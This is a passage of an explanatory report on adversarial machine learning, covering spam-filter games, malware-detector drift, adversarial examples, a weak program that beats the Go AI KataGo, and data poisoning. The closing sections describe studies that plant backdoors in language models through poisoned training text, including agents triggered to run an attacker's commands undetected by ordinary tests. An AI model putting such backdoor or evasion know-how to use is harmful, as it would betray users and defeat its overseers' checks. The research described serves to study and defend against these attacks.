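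Adaptation overlaps with manipulation (shaping a system's inputs, data or instructions to change its behaviour). A spammer who pads a message with harmless words is doing both.

### A game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter's operator each make one move. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, a standard method at the time. It gives each word a score according to how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the scores:

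score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message, for example whether a given word is present. The filter blocks any message whose score passes a threshold. A word like "free" raises the score, and words typical of ordinary mail lower it.

In the experiments, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and usually loses one point for each word added or replaced, so a disguise that takes more than about 20 changes usually loses points overall. The operator gains a point for each correct decision, loses a point for each missed spam message, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message blocked. The spammer knows every word score and the threshold, and assumes that the operator expects no disguise. The operator knows how the spammer gains and loses points, and assumes that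 the spammer will choose the working disguise that loses the fewest points.

The operator's move is to build a second filter that works backwards from this assumption. For each incoming message x′, it finds the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

When a filter accounts for spammers disguising their messages, a message that only just passes as legitimate becomes more suspicious, because disguised spam would also only just pass. If a message looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, it is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it before sending it.

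One of the two test collections came from a linguistics mailing list and held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, the two filters missed these numbers of spam messages:

| What the spammer did | Missed by the plain filter | Missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Left the spam unchanged | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
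| Added words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The plain filter went from missing about a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The second filter recovered nearly all of that loss when the spammer could only add words, but less when the spammer used synonyms.

In the same paper, Dalvi and colleagues also simulated drift, a change that no adversary causes, by training the filters on the linguistics collection and running them on a different set of 1,431 emails. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second set, whereas a handful of words chosen to defeat a filter could make it useless. The test covered a single switch between two collections, so it can't show that drift is generally mild.

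The second filter succeeded, but against a simulated spammer that followed exactly the strategy the filter was built to expect. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. They studied attackers who have to learn about it instead, and found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which include simple word-scoring filters. An attacker's initial ignorance therefore gives such filters little protection. The assumption that the operator knows what the spammer wants, and what the spammer loses by making each change, looks at least as doubtful as the one Lowd and Meek rejected.

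Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. In the version where the spammer added words, the filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the game continued. The spammer padded messages with innocent-looking words until the retrained filter associated those words with spam, then dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, so the spammer went back to using them.

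### Attack and repair

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers misspelled suspicious words and added harmless ones to get past text filters, then in 2005 began putting the whole message inside an attached picture. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and with software that read the text in them. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spam programs. Defenders, in turn, trained classifiers on the pictures' visual features. Image spam declined, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

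Biggio and Roli describe a reactive cycle in which the attacker analyses the defence and devises an attack, and the designer then analyses the attack and devises a countermeasure. They recommend that designers also simulate attacks before deploying a system. But they doubt that game-theoretic models capture what real attackers do, because adversarial learning lacks the well-defined rules of a board game and attackers may have aims other than those in the model.

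Responding to attacks only after they appear can still be a sensible policy. Biggio and Roli accept that in some applications it is more convenient and effective than trying to prevent every future attack, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) mentions abstract models in which a defender who only learns from past attacks can compete with one who plans ahead. But past attacks are a poor basis for forecasting how well a system will handle new ones. In 2004, for example, no test on text spam, however large, could have estimated what share of spam a filter would catch when the message was inside an image.

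### How far malware detectors decline

Researchers have measured decline in performance most thoroughly in malware detectors, partly because large archives record when each file first appeared. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) argues that many published scores are too high. Some studies train detectors on files that are newer than the test files, and others use an unrealistic share of malware. In experiments on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, Kan and colleagues found that well-known detectors could perform up to 50% worse than the biased tests suggested.

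A longer record comes from Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years up to 2025. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of malware caught (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Six detectors that examined apps without running them scored between 88 and 92 out of 100 on apps from 2014. They averaged between 39 and 44 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and between 28 and 36 on apps from 2018 to 2025, though scores varied widely from year to year. *Moirae* (2026) reports a slower decline over a later period, with one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 falling from 92% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021.

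Malware authors adapt to detection systems. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise the code until nothing detects it. But malware also changes for other reasons. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) repeats a division into natural change, such as bug fixes and new functions, environmental change, such as new software libraries, and change meant to evade detection. A fall in a detector's score does not show which kind of change caused it.

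A good part of the change in Android apps was probably drift rather than evasion. Kamol and colleagues measured how much apps had changed since 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware, especially in the structure of their code. The makers of harmless apps have no reason to evade a malware detector.

These figures are also hard to read as adaptation because nobody was using the laboratory detectors on real phones in 2018, so malware authors cannot have been responding to them. They were responding to the commercial products of the day. If g stands for those products, such experiments measure R(f, P(g)), not how much worse f would do against opponents trying to evade f itself. *Moirae* also tested a system of language-model agents that had no training on the older apps, and its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021. The system coped better with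 drift, but no malware author of those years was trying to evade it, and a recent language model may have learned about the malware of 2021 from its training text.

Windows detectors have held up better, at least over shorter periods. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of files and tested it on the next 11. Its ability to rank malware above harmless files barely fell. Problems appeared first in false alarms and in new malware families (groups of related programs). The researchers had set the detector to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in one month it flagged 0.62%. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of monthly malware, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of that malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families.

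*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) best separates the effect of a detector's age from the effect of evasion. They trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every malicious file ranks above every harmless one. The detector scored 0.997, so three months of ordinary change did almost no damage. The score was 0.90 for new malware families and 0.57 for 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on a public scanning service had caught at first.

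The score falls when malware is rare, and half the files in the first test were malware, so the drop from 0.997 exaggerates the difference. The other two results are easier to compare. Malware made up about 2% of the test with evasive files and about 1% of the test with new families, yet the detector did much worse on the evasive files, even though some of them may have escaped the antivirus products by luck. Age can't explain the gap, because the evasive files came from all 64 weeks and most were as old as the training data.

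### Changing the problem

A malware author usually changes the file but keeps the same aim, while an enemy in war can change the aim too. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, treat AI as a cheap form of prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information from data. AI works best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Once AI becomes good at solving a given problem, they write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The enemy may invent tactics that are hard to detect or pursue aims that nobody anticipated. If AI makes targeting more efficient, the enemy may present targets that are more controversial to strike.

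Suppose software recognises 95 of every 100 missile launchers, and the enemy responds by parking the launchers next to hospitals. The software still recognises 95 of every 100, so its error rate is no higher than before, even when inspectors measure it in the field. But the commander can no longer strike most of the launchers it finds. The system is less useful than forecast, and measuring its error rate does not reveal this.

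For reasons like these, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars fought with AI to become longer and less decisive, while many others expect them to become faster. They argue from incentives and the history of military automation, and offer no measurements. Their essay gives planners good grounds to expect opponents to respond, but not to predict how or how soon.

### A machine among people

A system's record against one kind of opponent may also be a poor guide to how it will do against another. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a hacking tournament for computers. More than 100 American teams had registered and seven reached the final, where an air gap cut their machines off from outside help (Brumley, 2018). The machines had to find flaws in software, exploit them against rivals and repair their own copies. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final lasted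 96 rounds and a little over nine hours. A system called Mayhem won the $2 million prize, and DARPA (2016) announced that it was expected to be invited to the human tournament at the DEF CON hacker conference.

Mayhem came last there, 15th out of 15. In the final scores published by the organisers, LegitBS (2016), it had 72,047 points, less than 2% below the team in 14th place, while the winners had 113,555. It had overtaken human teams many times during the game. LegitBS corrected the scores afterwards because of an error in how the game engine replayed the attacks.

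The scores don't show that anyone changed tactics because of Mayhem, though the result can look like an example of machines failing against adaptable people. The human teams may simply have been stronger than the other six machines. Mayhem's first place among machines did not predict its rank among people. Computerworld had reported before the human contest that Mayhem was not expected to do well, so observers who took the new opponents into account predicted the result correctly.

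A result from 2016 is also a poor guide to what machines can do now. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that in DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. They repaired 68% of those and discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The 86% success rate is impressive, but it estimates how well the systems find a fixed set of flaws, and an opponent who had studied the systems might hide flaws differently.

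### What retraining recovers

Operators can often recover much of the loss by retraining a detector on recent cases. In the last two months of the Windows study, a detector retrained every month missed 5 of every 1,000 malware samples, against 38 for the one left alone. Kamol and colleagues tried a method that retrains each month on 400 newly labelled apps. It raised the F1 score to 87 for 2016 and 2017 and to 71 for 2018 to 2025, roughly double the scores of the unchanged detectors. But results depend heavily on the method. Another one scored only 21 on the later years, lower than any of the six unchanged detectors.

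Developers can wait to retrain a model until software detects drift, instead of retraining on a fixed schedule. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that this approach reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average and required about 40% fewer models.

The larger problem is delay, because somebody has to establish which recent files are malicious before the detector can learn from them. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before a final scan of the files they labelled harmless, since antivirus products often catch up late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) puts the wait for reliable labels at ten days to more than two years. Analysts can also label only a limited number of files. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that an average company can examine about 80 samples a day by hand, while developers may submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store.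 At 80 a day, the 400 labels a month would take five days' work, which is feasible but would cover only a tiny share of the files that arrive.

The earlier illustration can be extended to show what the delay costs. Suppose that after each retraining the filter catches 95% of hostile messages for a days, until the senders find a new form. It then catches 50% for d days, until the operator has labelled enough examples and retrained it. The average catch rate over time is

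(95a + 50d) / (a + d)

If the senders need 10 days and the operator needs 30, the average is about 61%. If the operator cuts its delay to 5 days, the average rises to 80%. A test run straight after each retraining would show 95% every time. The operator can shorten its delay, d, by hiring more staff, but the senders' time, a, depends on the senders, so a forecast for next year has to include a guess about how quickly they will work.

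Retraining also gives opponents new ways to attack, because they supply some of the data the detector learns from. Biggio and Roli cite an experiment in which a spam filter trained on spam containing ordinary words later blocked legitimate mail. Some operators avoid waiting for labels by training the model on its own predictions, but *Machine Learning (In) Security* warns that this exposes the model to the same kind of corruption and may lower its detection rate over time.

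An operator who retrains a malware classifier only when a drift detector signals drift depends on both systems. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied attacks on drift detectors and malware classifiers working together, and found that attacks designed for the classifiers work differently against the detectors. An operator who tested only the classifier under attack would therefore not learn how the two will behave together.

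## Failures that chance rarely finds and a search finds quickly

An opponent who wants to exploit a system first has to find something it gets wrong. This is often not hard, even when the system is right 99 times in 100 or outplays every human at its task, because many of the cases it handles correctly can lie very close to cases it gets wrong.

### Average error and worst-case error

Call E the set of all inputs that a system gets wrong. An ordinary test estimates the chance that an ordinary input x falls in E:

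average error = P[x ∈ E]

Worst-case error is the error rate when an adversary picks the most damaging inputs within its reach. Suppose the adversary can change any input, but only by a distance of ε or less. If d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest input in E, then

worst-case error = P[d(x, E) ≤ ε]

A hypothetical checkpoint camera misjudges 10 of 1,000 vehicles, and small changes by the drivers would make it misjudge another 400. Its average error is 1% and its worst-case error is 41%, but a test on the 1,000 unaltered vehicles measures only the average error. The worst-case error also depends on how much a driver can change. Someone who can repaint the whole vehicle has a larger ε than someone who can only choose when to arrive, so the same camera has a different worst-case error against each of them.

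### How near the nearest error is

For one simple kind of system, basic geometry gives the distance exactly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses that geometry to connect the mistakes image classifiers make on noisy pictures with the mistakes an attacker can find.

Software stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 points takes 150,528 numbers, three for each point. Gaussian noise adds to each number a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and gives one of two answers, depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. For any picture it classifies correctly, the altered versions it gets wrong therefore all lie on the other side of a flat boundary.

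Let D be the distance from the picture to that boundary. Noise pushes the picture in every direction at once, but only the push straight towards the boundary matters. That one component is itself a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many numbers the picture has. A mistake happens when it exceeds D, so the error rate m under noise is

m = 1 − Φ(D/s), which gives D = s · Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For m = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so with s = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

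The noise is much longer than that. Its typical length is s√n for a picture of n numbers, because the squares of all the small changes add up.

| Numbers in the picture | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

When a picture consists of three numbers, the nearest error is further from the original than a typical noisy copy is, but with 150,528 numbers the error is nearly 170 times closer than the noisy copy. Almost all of the random noise lies in directions that don't affect the answer, while an opponent who knows which direction does can put the entire change there.

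Weaker noise is even less likely to cause an error. At s = 0.01, the noise is still about 3.9 long, or 17 times the distance to the boundary, but the chance that it crosses the boundary is about 1 in 10¹¹⁹. Even with an error 0.23 away, a tester could add noise like this to every photograph ever taken and never see a mistake.

Better average performance helps less than one might hope. If developers cut the error rate at s = 0.1 from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the distance to the nearest error grows from 0.23 to about 0.48. The classifier then makes errors 10,000 times less often under noise, but the opponent's change only has to be about twice as large.

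### Same mistakes, different routes

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of possible pictures. In the slices they describe, a mistake found by adding noise and one found by deliberate search lay in the same connected region, and the second differed only in being closer to the original picture. The first failure is accidental and the second is induced, but both come from the same weakness in the classifier.

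Tests with noise can therefore give some warning about attacks. Ford and colleagues ran such tests on several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of the defences improved performance in noise. The developers could have learned that something was wrong without building an attack.

The formula is only an approximation for neural networks, because they are not linear. The researchers tested several image classifiers by finding the noise level at which each picture was misclassified 1% of the time, then searching for the nearest mistake. Most results were close to the linear prediction. With one picture of a panda, about one noisy copy in a thousand was classified as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, so the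 poodle calculation overstated how much an opponent needed to change the picture. Even nearer mistakes may exist, since a search is not guaranteed to find the nearest one.

Some models do not follow the formula at all. Training one handwritten-digit recogniser to resist small deliberate changes worked, but did not make it any better at handling noise. Such training can also make a model worse in other ways. Under the most severe loss of contrast, a model trained against attacks was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary model.

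If a classifier gets at least 1% of the noisy versions of a picture wrong, then at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 2.33 × s of an image it gets wrong, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. This follows from a theorem about the bell curve and holds for any classifier. It does not show how far the clean picture is from an error.

This geometry doesn't apply directly to a board game or a text message, where an opponent can't change a move or a word by 0.23, so the evidence there has to come from actual searches.

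### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose a self-driving program crashes in one situation in a million. A thousand random test drives have about a 0.1% chance of including one of those situations, so the program will almost certainly pass. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) instead tested simulated driving and the control of a simulated humanoid mainly on situations chosen to cause failure. The method corrects for that choice, so it still gives an unbiased estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use. It found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours, where random testing needed days and could miss them.

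Rare failures are hard to search for because a search has almost nothing to learn from until it finds one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* got around this by first studying related systems that failed more often. A failure's rarity in the finished product is therefore weaker protection than it seems, since the same failure may be common in an earlier version.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

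The best-known demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned mainly by playing against itself. It plays better the more future positions it examines before each move, and at 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best human players.

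In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could consult KataGo's network about any position but could not see the numbers inside the network. Its first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting KataGo to pass too early and so end the game while behind. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

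When the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, it found an unrelated weakness, even though the repair had looked complete. The new attack also worked against the original program. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it defeats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. A human player would see this danger coming. Looking further ahead helped KataGo only somewhat. It still lost 82% of 50 games when it searched a million positions a move, and 72% of another 50 when it searched ten million, which takes more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

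KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning, and for most of each lost game it put that chance above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so it would have given no warning until the game was lost. The Air Force's recognition program was similarly overconfident, staying 90% confident while getting three-quarters of cases wrong.

People could also exploit the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public Go server, without software help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several leading programs.

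Ratings are a common way to forecast results in sport and games, and they rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. The attacker breaks this assumption because it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to amateurs. A rating summarises results against opponents who try to play well, which the attacker was not trained to do.

### Why years of strong play had not revealed it

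KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly, both to play against and to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo had also spent years in training playing against itself, which was a strong opponent.

To judge whether a group of stones is safe, a player has to count certain empty points next to it or enclosed by it. In a forum post quoted by luigi in *Ars Technica article about go*, David Wu, the creator of KataGo, guessed that the network learned to count these points by moving along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. He calls this an oversimplification. Because a ring has no ends, the network would count the same points repeatedly and greatly overestimate the group's safety.

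Wu estimates that the shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Even where it should fail, the group often survives for other reasons, so the shortcut still gives the right answer. Training therefore put hardly any pressure on the network to learn a better method. More games of the same kind would have reinforced the shortcut, and professional games contain too few large rings to correct it.

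The weakness was already partly known. Wu had tested two other programs a couple of years earlier and seen that they too misjudged ring-shaped groups. But nobody had built an opponent that steered towards such positions. Until someone did, the misjudgement came up occasionally, and a forecaster with a full record of KataGo's games would have been right to call it rare.

Even a test made up of hostile cases can miss a weakness like this. Every opponent KataGo faced in training and in its public games was hostile in the sense that it was trying to win. But nearly all of them tried to win by playing good Go, which seldom leads to the positions that KataGo misjudged.

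### Three attempts to repair it

Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, calls the result partially successful because the retrained networks beat the original attacker but lost to it again after it was trained further. Wang and colleagues found that the further-trained attacker won 47% of 400 games against a 2023 network that searched 4,096 positions a move.

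*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then examined three defences more systematically. The first was Wu's continued training on positions from known attacks. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the convolutional design had caused the trouble with rings, the transformer should have fixed it.

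All three lost to newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks added to training, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Known attacks added to training, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

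These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers were different and the defenders looked ahead by different amounts. The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race defender won only 4% once the defender examined 4,096 positions a move. Winning 42% at the deepest setting took a different attacker, which used 26% as much computing as the defender had used in total.

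The arms race is the most instructive case for prediction. The final defender beat the original attacker and the eight from earlier rounds, usually losing no more than a few games in a hundred. Testing it against those nine would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. Yet the attacker that beat this defender in 81% of games had never played any of the earlier defenders and needed less than 5% as much computing as the defender.

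Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. This is consistent with the 5% figure because the defender's total includes learning to play Go. A defender who always saw the next attack in advance could keep up with modest computing, but one who sees each attack only after losing to it cannot predict how many games it will lose.

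Part of the outcome was still predictable. Most of the reliable new attacks again used a ring of stones, with differences in its size, its position or the stones inside it that a human would hardly notice. After the first study, an observer could reasonably have forecast that the next successful attack would involve a ring, but not which ring. Even that forecast would have been wrong about the attack that won 91% of games. That attack relied on a different blunder, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

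### Results since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two network designs in one program. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the combined network cut the attacker's measured chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. It judged rings better, and the program also played better in general. But the 24 games come from the original attacker, and the arms-race defender also did well against an old attack before it lost to a new one.

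Other researchers have looked for blind spots in games that have been completely solved, where they can check every move. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study of Nim, a children's matchstick game with a known perfect strategy. Heavily trained programs still missed the best move in some positions, and on larger boards their predictions were close to guesswork. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes an older case, in which two programs for the board game awari were reputed to play almost perfectly. A comparison with the full solution showed that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Neither study involved an attacker, but they suggest that a program with a strong reputation from ordinary play can still make many mistakes.

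Nobody can make that comparison for a game as large as Go. Game theorists measure worst-case play by exploitability, roughly how much a perfect opponent could gain against a given player. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* reports exploitability calculations for games with up to 30 billion states, about 100,000 times larger than most earlier studies had managed. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states. A successful attack on a Go program therefore shows only that the program's worst case is at least that bad, and a search that finds no attack may have missed one.

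### Access and precision in the field

A fair objection is that these experiments make attacks look easier than they would be in the field. The Go attacker could practise on a copy of its target for an unlimited number of games, with no penalty for losing. The image experiments assume that a computed change reaches the classifier exactly as intended. An army trying to fool an enemy's drone has a harder job, because it may never have seen the drone's software and may get only one chance, through rain, dust and an unknown camera.

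The Go results partly support the sceptic's point about access. Without further training, the attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never practised on. How much a 3.5% success rate matters depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. An opponent who can try 20 times without consequences has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. That might be good enough for a fraudster testing stolen cards, but not for a missile crew who will come under fire after the first attempt.

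The human expert who beat KataGo needed records of earlier games but no access to its network. People then used the same method to beat several other programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Finding the weakness had required access to a copy of KataGo, but once someone had described it, a skilled player could exploit it in systems that no outsider had examined. Secrecy therefore protects a military system less if an opponent can download another system that has the same design or training method.

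The need for precision is a more serious obstacle for an opponent, at least when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Cameras and file formats alter pictures in ways an opponent can't fully control, which may wipe out a carefully computed change. But such alterations can also make the defender's system less accurate, even when nobody is attacking it. Ford and colleagues report a classifier that was 57% accurate on pictures with heavy noise but only 10% accurate after ordinary compression of the same kind of picture, though people could barely see a difference. An operator therefore can't count on rough field conditions to cancel an opponent's changes without also hurting the system's performance.

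An opponent in the field does not always need a tiny change. The distance of 0.23 matters when a person might inspect the picture and notice something odd. If no one is looking, a much larger and cruder alteration will work. Siva Kumar and colleagues list an attack in which specially designed glasses stopped a recognition system from identifying the wearer's face. The glasses work through a real camera, so these failures are not limited to digitally altered images. But this was a laboratory demonstration, which gives little evidence of how often the trick would succeed at a guarded entrance.

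There is little evidence of such attacks in actual use. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and judged that eight involved some malicious intent. In two of those, the supposed culprit was software. Only one of the eight was a clear case of somebody deceiving a sensor, by spoofing a biometric check. The count fits the sceptic's view that accidents are far more common, at least among incidents that people notice and report. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in war or espionage, where the victim may not know it was fooled and the attacker has good reason to keep quiet.

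## Corrupted data and behaviour planted in training

The Go attackers had to find a weakness that KataGo's training had left by accident. An adversary with access to the data a system learns from may be able to add one instead. Data poisoning means placing material in training or reference data to change what a system later does, and an adversary can do it long before the operator switches the system on.

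Kostopoulos describes four stages in the handling of military data: creation, collection, organisation and use. An opponent might alter data deceptively during collection, intercept them in transit or modify them through a cyberattack. The effect on a forecast depends on how the system uses the data. Training data shape the model, so deleting corrupted files afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from them. A model can also learn from corrupted data in a later update, after it has passed its acceptance test.

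Reference data are the records a finished system looks up, such as a library of radar signatures or an archive of reports. Corrupting them does not change the model, and the operator can repair the fault by correcting the entry once someone notices it. But testers who check the system's answers against the same library will miss the error, as with the mislabelled launchers.

### Damage, bias and hidden conditions

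Suppose a recognition model misclassifies 1% of vehicles of every kind, and the operator tests it on 10,000 correctly labelled pictures, 500 of which show missile launchers. An adversary who wants to degrade the model generally might corrupt the training data until the model misclassifies 6% of every kind. An adversary who wants a specific bias might instead make the model classify every launcher as a lorry. The test would then show errors on all 500 launchers and about 95 other vehicles, which is also about 6%. In both cases the operator sees that something is wrong, and a breakdown by kind of vehicle shows whether launchers are the problem.

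The adversary might instead plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present, as the malicious supplier described by Siva Kumar and colleagues does. Suppose the trigger is a pattern on the roof that makes the model classify a launcher as a lorry. No launcher in the test carries the pattern, so the test error stays at 1%, both overall and for launchers.

Testing more cases hardly helps. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 independent ordinary cases, the operator can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such cases. That doesn't limit how often it will occur in use, because the adversary decides when the trigger appears.

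A backdoor also gives the adversary an advantage in predicting the system. An adversary usually has to experiment on an untouched model to learn which inputs cause errors. One who planted a backdoor already has a good idea of what the model will do when the trigger appears, while the operator does not, even after testing the model.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on poisoning assumed that an adversary controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so under this assumption an adversary would need a very large amount of poisoned material to attack the largest ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic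 and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

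The planted behaviour was narrow and harmless in itself. The model was meant to produce gibberish when a set phrase appeared in its input and to write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

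The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share about 22 times smaller. The extra clean text in the larger models' training data did little to weaken the attack.

In a second experiment, researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a phrase made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's. Similar-looking phrases sometimes triggered the switch at first, but did so much less often after further training on clean text. This makes a backdoor harder to search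 for than the weakness in KataGo, because a tester whose guess is nearly right may see nothing unusual.

The study does not show that 250 documents could corrupt a chatbot in public use. Developers train a model further before they release it, and in the researchers' own test this further training removed the planted behaviour. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened the language switch. Anthropic writes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that an adversary's main difficulty is getting material into a developer's training set. The researchers did not face that difficulty because they were poisoning their own models.

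Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage is smaller when the defender doesn't know what to look for.

### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the two main gaps, later training and more harmful behaviour, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an AI agent, a language model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools. The tools here were typed computer commands, and the planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the adversary.

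The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that someone would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was the kind of ordinary text that the intended victim's requests would naturally contain. The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger for which the finished agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
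|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Measuring success over 32 attempts makes sense for an adversary who gets many chances, but the success rate of a single attempt is lower. The increase with model size is worrying, though three small models are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned agents never ran the command on a standard set of clean tasks, and they ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts on copies of the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

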